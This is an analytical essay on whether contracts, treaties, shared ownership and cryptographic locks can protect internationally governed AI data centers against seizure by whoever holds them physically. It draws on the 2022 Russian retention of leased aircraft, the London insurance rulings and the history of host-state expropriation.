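# Whether legal and cryptographic controls over AI survive seizure of the hardware

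## Formal control, physical custody and the argument that custody wins

An authorization scheme is a set of legal or technical rules specifying who must consent before someone uses an asset. Examples include leases, shareholder votes, treaty clauses and cryptographic keys split among several holders. Several recent proposals for governing advanced AI rely on such schemes to give many countries, or investors worldwide, a say over systems that would run largely in one country.

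Physical custody is the kind of control that comes from possessing an asset and being able to keep others away from it by force. If a party with custody of a data center overrides the scheme of formal control, that is a seizure, and that party is the seizing party. Lawyers call a state's taking of private property expropriation, with or without compensation, and call it nationalization when the state takes a whole firm or industry. The seizing party may issue a decree and promise payment, or it may simply send soldiers. In either case the excluded parties still have their contracts, votes and keys, but it is an open question what these are then worth.

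### The parts of a data center and who controls them

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The processors sit in cabinets called racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 processors and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the processors and passes the heat to water. Large chillers then expel it outdoors. Electricity comes from the grid, an on-site power plant or both, usually with diesel generators in reserve. A fast network connects the processors so that thousands can work on one model.

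Two further parts, the software and the model weights, are information and have no fixed place. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and together with the right software they are enough to run the model. Another part is the people who know how to keep all of it working.

These parts rarely have a single owner. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the largest site of OpenAI's Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas, had all eight of its buildings running by November 2026, with computing power equal to about a million Nvidia H100 chips and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. The developer, Crusoe (2025), designed each building to run up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors on a single network. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Crusoe would build and operate the campus with capital from two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and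 Primary Digital Infrastructure. According to press reports compiled in Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, Oracle has a 15-year lease on the site and rents the computing power to OpenAI, and JPMorgan lent $9.6 billion. At two of the seven American sites surveyed in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), SoftBank is to own the hardware instead.

At Abilene, the landlord runs the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI decides which models to load. Each can obstruct the others. None has full custody, because no company's security guards could keep out the Texas police or the US Army.

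A government can also have a legal claim to a data center without having custody of it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, describe two grounds on which states claim authority over a data center. The host state, where the data center stands, relies on territory, while the home state, where the company that owns or runs it is based, relies on the company's nationality. Both may claim the same data center at once. Whether a claim becomes actual control, they write, depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) emphasizes operational control, which is the practical ability to observe the system, make decisions about it, check those decisions and act on them. Troops can seize the building without gaining operational control.

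### Four kinds of seizing party

The host state is the obvious candidate to seize the hardware, because it controls the police, the army and the power lines. The agreements that President Trump announced in May 2025 with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could place large clusters of American-designed chips in such states. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* lists the host-country environment among the risks that ordinary commercial siting decisions miss. But a host with enough force to take the chips may still lack the engineers, spare parts and software updates needed to keep them running.

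A home state has fewer of those gaps, especially when it is also the host, as the United States is at Abilene. Most of the staff live in the country, and many of the suppliers are subject to its laws. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for the United States to expropriate American AI companies. Official policy has so far been milder. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the US government owns equity and regards the stakes as bids for control. Buying shares falls short of seizure, but it shows that the government wants to do more than regulate.

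A faction is a group of soldiers or officials who act without the rest of the state, or against it. Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that advanced AI could make coups easier by automating intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work. A faction may hold a site for days while courts, ministries and most of the army still oppose it.

The operating company differs from the other parties because it controls the passwords, staff and daily operations but has hardly any force. It can break a contract with its foreign partners and keep operating, as long as the host state allows it. Any project that hires a private developer takes on this risk.

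### Two proposals that depend on authorization schemes

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sketches an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first global satellite communications network. Its nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving the other countries real influence over a small number of decisions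 while the United States runs the project day to day.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that abide by the limits on training, and the remaining 23% would be for sale, including to companies, which would get no votes. Most questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what values to build into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

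The condition about founders matters because the United States could otherwise clear the two-thirds bar alone. If companies bought the whole 23% and the count left out their voteless shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. Yet MacAskill's draft treaty text mentions only the share of votes and omits the founders' condition. The draft also lists enforcement of the project's own agreements among the major decisions. The other members together hold at most 48% on the plan's main figures, so they could never vote to enforce the treaty against the United States without its consent.

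MacAskill proposes technical safeguards in addition to voting rules. Half of the project's computing power would be on US territory, and he warns that the United States might take "full control of the data centres after creating AGI". To guard against this, he proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use, and encrypted weights whose parts the founders would hold separately. In a note to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he admits that the United States plausibly would not accept the kill switches and that he has grown more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

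Bostrom's plan starts from company law. A publicly traded corporation, "AGI Corp" in his example, would be based in the United States and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, including rivals, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. Some classes of share would carry far more votes than others. The US government would keep its power to regulate the company and halt unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalize it, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

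Bostrom knows that such a promise is fragile. He thinks AGI firms may be easier targets than defense contractors, because they could earn enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for lost jobs. So he adds other protections: lobbying, treaties, overseas holding companies, data centers and weights kept abroad, and a switch that would halt American data centers unless enough countries kept sending signed messages. But he relies mainly on property law and shareholders' self-interest. He expects property law to hold better than a newly invented scheme because it is old and deeply rooted. And if politicians and wealthy families own shares, they have their own reasons to oppose confiscation.

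When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that some countries, such as China, lack secure property rights. Bostrom answered that a Chinese version of the model would by definition give foreign investors reasonably reliable assurances, so weak property rights make the model less likely to come about but no less attractive if it does. This is a fair defense of the ideal, but it assumes that such assurances would hold against a government that physically controls the buildings, which is the point in dispute.

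### The argument that custody wins

The case against both designs needs three premises.

1. A rule about a data center binds a party only if someone can enforce it against that party.
2. Enforcement happens at the data center, and there it takes either force or the cooperation of whoever has custody.
3. A custodian who defects withdraws its cooperation and keeps everyone else's force out.
4. Therefore no rule about the data center binds a custodian who defects.

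The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to find a false premise. Anyone who relies on one of the kinds of protection is in effect claiming that one of the premises is false.

| Protection | Premise in dispute | Why the premise might be false |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges, shared ownership | 1 | Governments may keep a rule out of habit or interest |
| Legal title | 2 | Courts, insurers and buyers elsewhere can refuse to recognise the seizing party as owner |
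| Compensation claims | 2 | The owner can pursue the seizing state's property in other countries |
| Coded locks, encryption | 2 | The asset stays unusable until absent key holders act |
| Remote disablement | 2 | Outsiders can switch the equipment off from a distance |
| Support dependence | 2 | Foreign suppliers can withhold parts, updates and specialists |
| Domestic courts | 3 | Officials may obey a judge and stop cooperating with the seizure |
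| Operating knowledge | 3 | Engineers can refuse to work for the new master |
| Siting | 3 | One custodian's defection leaves the other sites beyond its reach |

Premise 1 is too strong as a general statement about law, because governments comply with many rules that nobody could force on them. Bostrom's use of shareholders is meant to give them more reasons to comply. But this kind of protection works mainly by making a seizure less likely. Once a government has decided that the hardware is worth angering its own investors, their shares do not stop the chips from running.

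Premise 2 has the most exceptions. The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that investment treaties can give a foreign investor a direct claim against the host state, covering loans, leases, permits and grid-access rights as well as shares. This protection is not automatic and depends on the treaty's text and the investor's nationality. The investor can bring such a claim without access to the site. Someone must still enforce the tribunal's award, but this can happen in a country where the seizing state owns property and does not control the police. Technical locks are a more radical exception, because if a machine will not run without a key, no one has to enforce anything at the moment of seizure. This holds only as long as the seizing party, which has the hardware and time to work on it, cannot bypass the lock.

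Premise 3 is worded as if the custodian were one person with one will. A state is thousands of people, and some of them guard the hardware while others know how to restart the cooling. The premise is close to true for a united government that has planned the seizure, but much less true for a colonel with two hundred men.

The argument that custody wins also applies against a seizing party if some of the company's data centers are in other countries. Bostrom mentions that if the United States broke its word, foreign governments could, as a last resort, seize the company's data centers on their own territory. That remedy works only if physical custody overrides formal control there too.

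### Use, denial and redress

The argument that custody wins depends heavily on what it means for a rule to "bind" the custodian. The rule might prevent the custodian from running the machines, or only make it pay afterwards. Three tests distinguish these cases: whether the seizing party can run the asset (use), whether others can stop it from doing so (denial), and whether the owner recovers the asset or its value (redress).

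Suppose a customer rents a car for a week and then keeps it. He has the key and can buy petrol, so he passes the test of use. If the rental company fitted a device that blocks the starter by radio, it has denial, at least until he finds and removes the device. If it holds a large deposit or good insurance, it has redress. Use, denial and redress vary independently. A well-insured company may be paid in full while the customer drives the car for years. If the car is instead blocked and sitting in a locked garage, the customer can't use it, but the company has neither the car nor the money.

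Model weights differ from a stolen car because a government can return the file and still keep a copy. Redress can therefore only mean money, and controls meant to deny access have to work before anyone makes a readable copy.

These tests matter in different ways for the two proposals. An investor in Bostrom's company who lost her shares but received their full value would have little to complain about as an investor, even if the government kept running the data centers. The eight smaller founders in MacAskill's project are trying to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), so damages awarded years later would do almost nothing for them. They need denial before the seizing party has had time to put the system to work.

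## Legal title against possession: Russia's retention of leased aircraft in 2022

Aircraft leasing companies are closer to the investor in Bostrom's company than to the founders of MacAskill's project, because they want their property or its value and care little who flies it in the meantime. In March 2022 Russia kept several hundred foreign-owned airliners whose owners were cancelling the leases and demanding the aircraft back, although the owners had title, contracts and a treaty on their side. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), a High Court judgment in London, gives the most detailed findings on what happened next. The judge had to decide whether the owners had lost their aircraft, on what day and through whose act, because their insurance depended on the answers.

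### How a lease protects an aircraft's owner

An airline can rent an aircraft for years from a lessor, a company that owns aircraft and rents them out. Airlines therefore hold the lessor's most valuable property throughout its working life, often in countries where the lessor has little presence. Several protections make this tolerable for the lessor.

If the airline defaults, the lease allows the lessor to terminate it and demand the aircraft back. The lessor usually holds some of the airline's money already. AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, took security deposits, letters of credit and regular payments towards future maintenance.

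Registering an aircraft abroad adds a regulator outside the airline's country. Under the Chicago Convention, the basic treaty of civil aviation, an aircraft can be registered in only one country at a time. AerCap's aircraft in Russia were registered in Bermuda and Ireland. Those two governments had transferred part of their supervision, including crew licensing, to Russia in agreements of 1999 and 2002. Bermuda could still suspend an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, which it needs to fly legally.

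The Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its protocol on aircraft give lessors a common set of remedies. Lessors record their interests in an international registry. If an airline defaults, they may take possession of the aircraft, remove it from its national register and export it, and the airline can sign an authorization for this in advance. Russia had joined the treaty. But to use these remedies, a lessor still needs a local official to clear the flight, a pilot on site to fly the aircraft and, if the airline refuses, a local court with police to enforce its orders.

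Insurance works differently, because an insurer in London can pay a lessor in Dublin even if the aircraft stay in Russia. The leases required the airlines to insure the aircraft, and the lessors also bought their own policies.

### From the invasion to the export ban

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The US government tightened its export controls on aircraft and parts the same day. On 25 February the European Union prohibited the supply of aircraft to Russia or for use there, and required existing leases to end by 28 March. Britain followed on 1 March with no grace period. The lessors' own governments set off the dispute by forcing them to end leases that several Russian airlines were looking for ways to continue. AerCap asked its Russian customers on 26 February to fly its aircraft to France, Spain or Ireland, and had terminated all their leases by 10 March.

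The Russian authorities first issued warnings and telegrams. On 27 February the prosecutor general announced that helping a foreign organization act against Russia's security could count as treason, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The Federal Air Transport Agency told airlines to report any lessor's demand for an aircraft, and on 4 March one of its regional offices sent a telegram telling airlines it was "extremely urgent" to apply for Russian registration. Another telegram that day put the technical records of leased aircraft, which any later buyer would need to judge an aircraft's condition, under special control. On 5 March the agency publicly recommended that airlines stop flying foreign-registered aircraft abroad, because other countries might detain them.

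Resolution 311 formally banned the export of aircraft and engines from 10 March. It made the customs service responsible for enforcement, with support from the interior ministry, the border guards and the National Guard. The government set the ban to expire at the end of 2022 and then extended it twice, to the end of 2025.

On 12 March Bermuda announced that it had suspended the airworthiness certificates of the aircraft operating in Russia, which should have grounded them. Two days later President Putin signed a law that let the Russian agency issue its own certificates for foreign-leased aircraft. A further resolution allowed airlines to register the aircraft in Russia without the owner's consent and without proof that the foreign registration had ended.

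Vitaly Savelyev, the transport minister, told a committee of the upper house on 22 March that Russia had already moved almost 800 aircraft to its own register. He said Western countries would not release any that went there for servicing, because "we took someone else's property". By June he was denying that Russia had expropriated anything. He argued that the airlines were still paying rent in roubles into special accounts at the central bank, and that the owners only had to convert the money and collect it but were unwilling to.

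### Airlines that tried to return their aircraft

For two weeks Russia was a divided custodian, not the united one that premise 3 assumes. The state could use force, while the airlines had the aircraft, the pilots and an interest in being able to lease again in future. Butcher found that at least eight airlines saw possible advantages in returning some of their aircraft.

Royal Flight, a charter airline, gave back 13 of the 15 aircraft it had leased from Western companies, although a contractor later said that the security service had threatened its managers with prison. Azur Air agreed with AerCap that it would fly a jet to Egypt, pull some circuit plugs and report a technical fault, and that AerCap would apply to have the aircraft arrested. David Houlihan of the lessor Dubai Aerospace Enterprise (DAE) travelled to Moscow to see his customers. After one meeting, a representative of the airline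 Nordwind called to tell him that two of DAE's jets were heading for Mexico City and that he should try to repossess them there. DAE recovered one of them.

Other airlines stalled or refused. Smartavia's chief executive said returning the aircraft would "kill his business". I-Fly's managers would meet Houlihan only at a hotel, and told him their employees might go to jail.

The export ban ended this leeway. Royal Flight had planned to fly its last two Western aircraft out on 11 March, but the authorities refused a flight permit. After that, lessors recovered aircraft from Russia only in rare cases, with government permission. Disagreement among the custodians had helped the lessors for only 14 days, and had mainly helped those whose customers were willing to take personal risks for them.

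### Pursuing the aircraft abroad

Once an aircraft left Russia, courts and police that Russia did not control could act against it. AerCap tracked its aircraft, terminated the lease if it had not already done so, and obtained a letter from the registering country confirming that the certificate of airworthiness was suspended. It then asked the country where the aircraft was landing to ground it.

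AerCap recovered only one aircraft in this way against the airline's will, a Nordwind jet that could not leave Turkey on 2 March. The Dominican Republic and Egypt let other aircraft leave despite AerCap's requests. The Azur jet stayed in Egypt for months, even though the airline had surrendered it on purpose. Ireland's ambassador there reported that Russia was pressing Egypt not to release such aircraft to lessors, and AerCap got the jet back only after meeting the Egyptian aviation minister in October.

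An Aeroflot jet landed in Sri Lanka on 2 June 2022, and AerCap obtained a court order for its arrest the same day. Russia threatened to withdraw a facility for exporting oil and gas to Sri Lanka, and Aeroflot announced that it would stop flying there. The Sri Lankan authorities released the aircraft after four days. Legal title can be enforceable in a third country, as the exceptions to premise 2 suggest, but that country's government has to accept the consequences of enforcing it.

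Savelyev said Russia had lost 78 of its 1,367 aircraft abroad, less than 6% of the fleet, and later put the loss at 75. The threat of arrest restricted Russia's routes more than it reduced its fleet. Savelyev said that the airlines would now fly abroad only with Russian aircraft or ones that had been on the Russian register from the start, and that the retained jets could go only to "friendly" countries. Between 10 March and May 2022 the aircraft in the London case left Russia only for Belarus and four Central Asian states.

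### Flying without Western support

Russia's fleet had 1,160 passenger aircraft in April 2022, about 700 of them leased from foreign companies, according to a development program that the prime minister approved that June. Foreign-made aircraft accounted for about 95% of passenger traffic. "Giving them up means leaving ourselves without aviation," Savelyev had told the committee in March.

By keeping the aircraft, Russia preserved most of its air travel, at least in the first year. On Savelyev's figures, Russian airlines carried 111 million passengers in 2021 and 95 million in 2022, a fall of about 14%. He blamed closed airports and said airlines would otherwise have carried another 19 million passengers. Maintaining this traffic also took 174 billion roubles of government support for the industry in 2022, including 110 billion for passenger transport. The government paid airlines by the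 passenger-kilometre because, as Savelyev explained later, they could otherwise have taken the money and parked the aircraft.

These figures come from a minister defending his own decision. Passenger totals also don't show how many jets were still fit to fly, how many had been stripped for parts to keep others in service, or whether flying had become more dangerous.

Predictions in 2022 varied widely. The European Union intended its ban on aircraft and parts to "degrade" the industry, and noted that factories in the EU, the United States and Canada had built three quarters of Russia's commercial fleet. In September, Putin asked how long Russia would go on flying the retained aircraft: "one year, two, three?" The June program was more optimistic, forecasting that at least 70% of the foreign fleet would remain operational until the end of 2025 and that foreign aircraft would still be flying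 in significant numbers in 2030. It also stated that Russian industry could not quickly replace the ones that wore out. The 2022 passenger total rules out a collapse within months, but it cannot confirm a forecast that runs to the end of 2025. A slow decline would not be surprising, since Iran kept some of its American F-14 fighters flying for decades after losing the manufacturer's support.

Some of the aircraft were of no use to Russia from the beginning. AirBridgeCargo, the country's largest cargo airline, flew freight between Asia, Europe and North America until sanctions ended that work, and it has not operated any of its aircraft since March 2022. In May of that year it asked the ministry for permission to export all 18, saying it had no prospect of keeping these types airworthy under sanctions. The ministry did not agree. According to an airline manager, the government wanted "something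 in return" for letting aircraft leave. In 2024 AirBridgeCargo got permission to return two Boeing 747s to a lessor with Chinese roots. One of DAE's aircraft, which was leased to I-Fly and which Houlihan called "a paperweight", has been standing at a Moscow airport without proper maintenance.

Whether an aircraft stayed in use depended as much on the work available inside Russia as on the supply of parts. A passenger jet could move from a foreign route to a domestic one, but an intercontinental freighter had no other routes to fly. The government also kept idle aircraft because they were still useful in negotiations.

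### What the Russian side paid

After taking the aircraft, Russia began trying to buy them. In September 2022 the newspaper Kommersant reported that the transport ministry was offering airlines 15-year loans at 1.5% from the National Wealth Fund to buy out foreign lessors. Industry sources told the newspaper that sanctions would prevent most of these deals. Insurance provided a way around the sanctions. European Commission guidance, last revised in December 2022, treated insurance as outside the ban if it benefited the non-Russian owner of a retained aircraft, and from August 2023 some lessors reached settlements with their former customers and Russian insurers.

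AerCap made six of these settlements by the end of 2023 and received $1.302 billion. DAE received $118.6 million for the aircraft it had leased to Aeroflot. In some cases the lessor gave up title in exchange.

The Russian side already had full use of the aircraft, but it probably paid for title because a jet with a disputed owner can never safely land in a country where the owner might have it impounded. Title therefore kept some value even against a seizing party, though that party largely set the price. Butcher accepted that the Russian side had been in "a very strong position" and had paid the most it was willing to pay, and that AerCap had no other way to recover anything promptly from parties in Russia.

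### The London judgment of 11 June 2025

The lessors who still had unpaid losses claimed against their own insurers. According to the court's summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), the six actions concerned 147 aircraft, 16 separate engines and one other piece of equipment, with an insured value of more than $4.5 billion. The trial lasted five months.

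Most of the dispute concerned which part of the policies applied. "Contingent" cover protected the lessor while the airline had the aircraft, in case the airline's own insurance did not pay. "Possessed" cover applied, broadly, once the lessor had the aircraft back. Butcher held that the contingent cover applied, because the aircraft had never come back. Each kind of cover was also divided into war risks, which included detention by a government, and all other risks. This second division mattered to AerCap because its loss after the Russian settlements came to $2.051 billion, but its war-risk cover had a limit of $1.2 billion.

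The war-risk insurers denied that there had been any loss, because the aircraft still existed and the owners still held title. Butcher asked whether, on any given day, the owners had more likely than not lost possession for good. Until about 8 March, a quick Russian victory was still possible, which made the future of the aircraft uncertain, and cooperative airlines were returning jets as late as 9 March. He dated the loss to 10 March, when the ban took effect and sanctions were in place for the foreseeable future. Later settlements that transferred title did not change his conclusion, because the owners had already lost access to the aircraft they sold.

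The insurers also disagreed about who had caused the loss. All-risks insurers would have to pay if the airlines had kept the aircraft for commercial reasons, and war-risk insurers if the government had detained them. Butcher found that the cause was Resolution 311, a war risk, because every airline had put obedience to the state before any other interest. Even the owner of Smartavia, which had plainly wanted to keep its jets and seemed the best example of a commercial decision, had waited for the government's instructions. Butcher also relied on out-of-court statements by Putin, who had said publicly that the ministry "simply refused to hand them over", and Savelyev, who had told parliament that the law prevented airlines from returning the aircraft.

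The aircraft's foreign registration had done little to get them back, but it mattered to the insurance claims. AerCap's policy limited the payment to $300 million if the government of an aircraft's country of registry detained it. The insurers argued that Russia had in effect become that country when Bermuda and Ireland transferred some of their supervision to it. Butcher called this "a surprising argument" and rejected it. For another lessor, Merx, the same clause would have excluded payment altogether.

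Some insurers had also tried to withdraw or narrow their war-risk cover before the loss. Most of the policies, though not AerCap's, allowed this, usually on seven days' notice. Most of the notices took effect after 10 March, too late to matter, but a few took effect earlier. The lessors relied on the "grip of the peril" doctrine, under which an insurer remains liable if the danger had taken hold of the property before the cover ended, even if the loss became total afterwards. Hausfeld's *Aviation disputes legal update on the Russian aircraft lessor policy claims* describes the judge's use of the doctrine as broad and favorable to the insured. The lessor Genesis still lost its claim against one syndicate, whose notice, the insurers said, had taken effect on the night of 2 March.

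Finally, Butcher held that American and European sanctions did not prohibit the insurers from paying. Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling* (2026) reports that AerCap was awarded just over $1 billion. It had sought roughly $2 billion under the all-risks cover.

### Appeals and the airlines' own policies

Part of this result is still open, because three groups of war-risk insurers, led by Fidelis, Lloyd's and Chubb, obtained permission to appeal on 31 March 2026. *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (Oddy, 2026) sets out the four grounds. Two concern the meaning of the contingent cover, and a third concerns the credit that AerCap must give for its Russian settlements. On the fourth, the insurers dispute that the owners suffered a total loss, arguing in part that the owners could still sell the aircraft to the Russian side at market value. The Court of Appeal refused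 to hear a separate challenge about interest. It ordered a five-day hearing on the four grounds but had not confirmed a date by mid-April. If the insurers win on total loss, AerCap could lose its largest single recovery from its own insurers.

Chubb and Fidelis, which had paid more than $340 million to AerCap and Merx, sued the reinsurers of the airlines' policies for a contribution towards that sum. The court dismissed their claims on 13 May 2026, according to *The Russian Aircraft Litigation* by the barristers' chambers 7KBW. Ch-aviation, a trade news service, reports that Fidelis paid AerCap $240 million and Chubb paid it $57.6 million.

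A further trial, due in October 2026, concerns the airlines' policies. Russian law required the airlines to insure with Russian companies, which then passed the risk to reinsurers in London and elsewhere. Simmons & Simmons' *The Russian Aircraft Litigation* says the reinsurance contracts contained "cut-through" clauses, which are meant to let a lessor claim directly from the reinsurer if the Russian insurer does not pay. Shortly before the trial opened, Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* reported that the reinsurers would argue that Russian law prevents such direct claims. The law of the state that seized the aircraft could therefore reduce what their owners recover in London.

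### Use, denial and redress

Russia was able to keep using the aircraft it most needed. The owners had little power to prevent this, and what power they had depended on other governments. Compensation was slow, but AerCap received a surprisingly large amount.

| Aircraft | Could Russia use them? | Could the owners stop it? | What did the owners get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger jets suited to domestic routes | Yes, with subsidies | Only on routes where they risked arrest | Settlements or insurance, after a year or more |
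| AirBridgeCargo's freighters | No, once their foreign routes had closed | Sanctions did this more than title | Insurance for most claimants; two jets went back to a lessor with Chinese roots |
| Two Boeing 737 MAX jets leased to S7 | No, Russia had banned the type from flying | They had no need to | Both aircraft, after an eight-month process |
| Aircraft abroad in the first two weeks | Only if they flew back to Russia | Usually only with the airline's help | Some of the aircraft |

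AerCap's accounts give the best measure of redress. By early 2026 the company had recovered roughly nine tenths of its insured loss, before any allowance for almost four years' delay, and some of that money depends on the appeal. A company statement carried by Stockwatch (2026) reports about $3 billion recovered since 2023, half of it in 2025. Adding the $1.302 billion from the Russian settlements to the $2.051 billion still outstanding after them implies an original insured loss of about $3.35 billion. In a results call transcribed by VectorShift, AerCap compared its recoveries with the $2.7 billion net charge it had recorded in 2022, a less strict measure that makes it look as if the company came out ahead.

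More than two fifths of the $3 billion that AerCap recovered came from the Russian side, and most of the rest came from insurers. AerCap did not need arbitration against the Russian state to obtain either sum. But this kind of compensation did little to discourage the seizure, because a state that knows insurers will pay the owners has less reason to expect to pay them itself.

### Where the comparison with AI hardware fails

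An airliner can earn money for decades, so Russia could accept a fleet that shrank a little each year, and the lessors could wait until 2025 for a judgment that would still be worth something. AI chips age much faster, and MacAskill's smaller founders could not wait years for a remedy in any case.

The manufacturers could not disable the aircraft remotely. The nearest equivalent was Bermuda's suspension of the aircraft's airworthiness certificates, which worked only on people who accepted Bermuda's authority. Russia issued its own certificates instead. A new law could not open a technical lock inside a chip, so the failure of Bermuda's suspension is evidence against legal controls on use, but it is only weak evidence about technical ones.

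Aircraft also earn much of their value by flying to other countries. This gave the owners their only real means of denying use of the aircraft, because a court might detain them at any foreign airport. A data center never leaves the host state, so its owner cannot repossess it in a place such as Dubai or have a sympathetic operator move it to one such as Egypt. The nearest substitute would be to block the data center's sales to foreign customers, which would hurt a party that seized it for revenue more than one that wanted to use the AI system itself.

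Insurance would be the hardest part of the case to repeat for data centers. The London trial concerned a little over $4.5 billion spread over 147 aircraft and many insurers, who still fought the claims for years. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene data center alone costs $31.2 billion, almost seven times as much, and it stands in one place. Insurers who can cancel within seven days would also have good reason to do so as a political crisis developed. If data center policies included the clause in Merx's policy, with the home state treated as the country of registry, an owner would receive nothing if its own government took the hardware.

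## Expropriation by host states and the owner's remedies

Unlike AerCap, the foreign owner of an oil field or a data center usually has to recover its money from the host state. More than a century of such disputes shows fairly clearly when states pay.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon gave the standard account of these disputes in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company builds, it can still go elsewhere, so the host state offers low taxes and long guarantees. Once the company has sunk its capital into wells or buildings it cannot move, it can no longer credibly threaten to leave. By then the project has also proved profitable, so the original terms look too generous and the government reopens them. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. He expected it to affect mines and oil fields more than industries in which the host still needs the company's next invention.

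A government can sometimes gain more by seizing a foreign-owned plant than by taxing it. Suppose a foreign company has spent $10 billion on a plant that will earn $2 billion a year for ten years. If the host state leaves the owner alone and taxes these profits at 25%, it collects $5 billion. If it seizes the plant and runs it less well, earning $1.5 billion a year, it collects $15 billion. Ignoring interest, seizure brings in an extra $10 billion.

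The taking also has costs. Suppose the state loses $4 billion in taxes because other investors stay away, and $2 billion through retaliation by the owner's government. A tribunal would award the owner the $10 billion it spent, and *p* is the chance that the state ends up paying. Taking is then the better choice if

10 > 4 + 2 + 10*p*

which is true whenever *p* is below 40%. The owner's legal protection does not have to make payment certain, only likely enough to change the government's choice.

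Higher prices can undo this protection. If the plant's profits double after it opens, the extra gain from taking it rises to $20 billion, while the costs come to at most $16 billion even if payment is certain. The law then deters a seizure only if the tribunal counts the higher profits in the damages.

### How often states have expropriated

The best-known count of expropriations is Stephen Kobrin's *Expropriation as an Attempt to Control Foreign Firms in LDCs* (1984). It counts "acts", each covering all the firms that a developing country took in one industry in one year. The series peaks at 83 acts in 1975 and falls to 17 by 1979. Michael Minor's *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy* (1994) continued the series and found only a handful of acts a year in the early 1980s and none from 1987 to 1992. Expropriations then resumed on a smaller scale, with oil and mining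 heavily over-represented.

Kobrin's explanation was that governments had learned to get what they wanted from foreign firms through taxes and regulation. Others point to the debt crisis of the 1980s, which left many governments in need of foreign capital. A third explanation is that by the late 1970s states had already taken the most attractive assets. The later seizures fit this explanation well, because Venezuela and Argentina both took oil assets they had opened to private investors in the 1990s.

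*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak.

Investment treaties do not explain the original decline well. The count of expropriations had already reached zero by 1989, when states had signed fewer than 400 of these treaties. Ten years later the total was more than 1,800. The treaties may have discouraged some takings since then. The counts leave out cases in which a government slowly drives an owner out through taxes and withheld permits.

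None of these explanations should give the owners of data centers much reassurance. If expropriations declined partly because there was little left to take, expensive new foreign-owned data centers give governments another opportunity.

### From a treaty to property that a court can sell

In an investment treaty, two states promise to compensate each other's investors for expropriation, and they usually let an investor take the host state to arbitration. Companies can arrange to have the nationality a treaty requires. ConocoPhillips, which is based in Houston, brought its claims against Venezuela through Dutch subsidiaries because the United States had no investment treaty with Venezuela.

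Many of these cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Usually each side appoints one arbitrator and a third presides. The tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction, whether the state broke the treaty and how much it owes. A state that loses can ask a separate committee to annul the award, but only on narrow grounds such as a serious breach of procedure.

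The other members of the ICSID Convention must then enforce the award's monetary obligations like a final judgment of their own courts. They would not have to enforce an order for the state to give back a data center.

The owner then faces sovereign immunity, which protects a state in other countries' courts. A state that has agreed to arbitration generally cannot use immunity to stop a court from recognizing the award. But a separate immunity against seizure generally covers its embassies, military equipment and central bank reserves. Commercial property is easier to seize, so owners look abroad for the state's oil cargoes, bank accounts and company shares.

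Much of that property belongs to state-owned companies, which are legally separate from the state. A creditor of the state can reach it only by proving that the company is the state's "alter ego", meaning the state controls the company so closely that a court should treat the two as one.

### Venezuela's 2007 oil takings

In the 1990s, when oil was cheap, Venezuela attracted foreign companies to its heavy oil with royalties as low as 1%. By 2007 the plants were running and oil was expensive. President Hugo Chávez's government demanded majority control for the state oil company, PDVSA. Several companies accepted smaller stakes, but ConocoPhillips refused, and the government took the company's interests in two heavy-oil ventures, Petrozuata and Hamaca, and in the offshore Corocoro project.

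ConocoPhillips brought one claim against Venezuela and another against PDVSA. In the first, an ICSID tribunal found in 2013 that the taking had been unlawful. *Note 9—Contingencies and Commitments*, from ConocoPhillips' accounts, records that the tribunal ordered Venezuela in March 2019 to pay about $8.7 billion plus interest, a sum it later reduced to $8.5 billion. A committee rejected Venezuela's application to annul the award in January 2025, almost 18 years after the taking. ConocoPhillips has collected little or nothing of this award.

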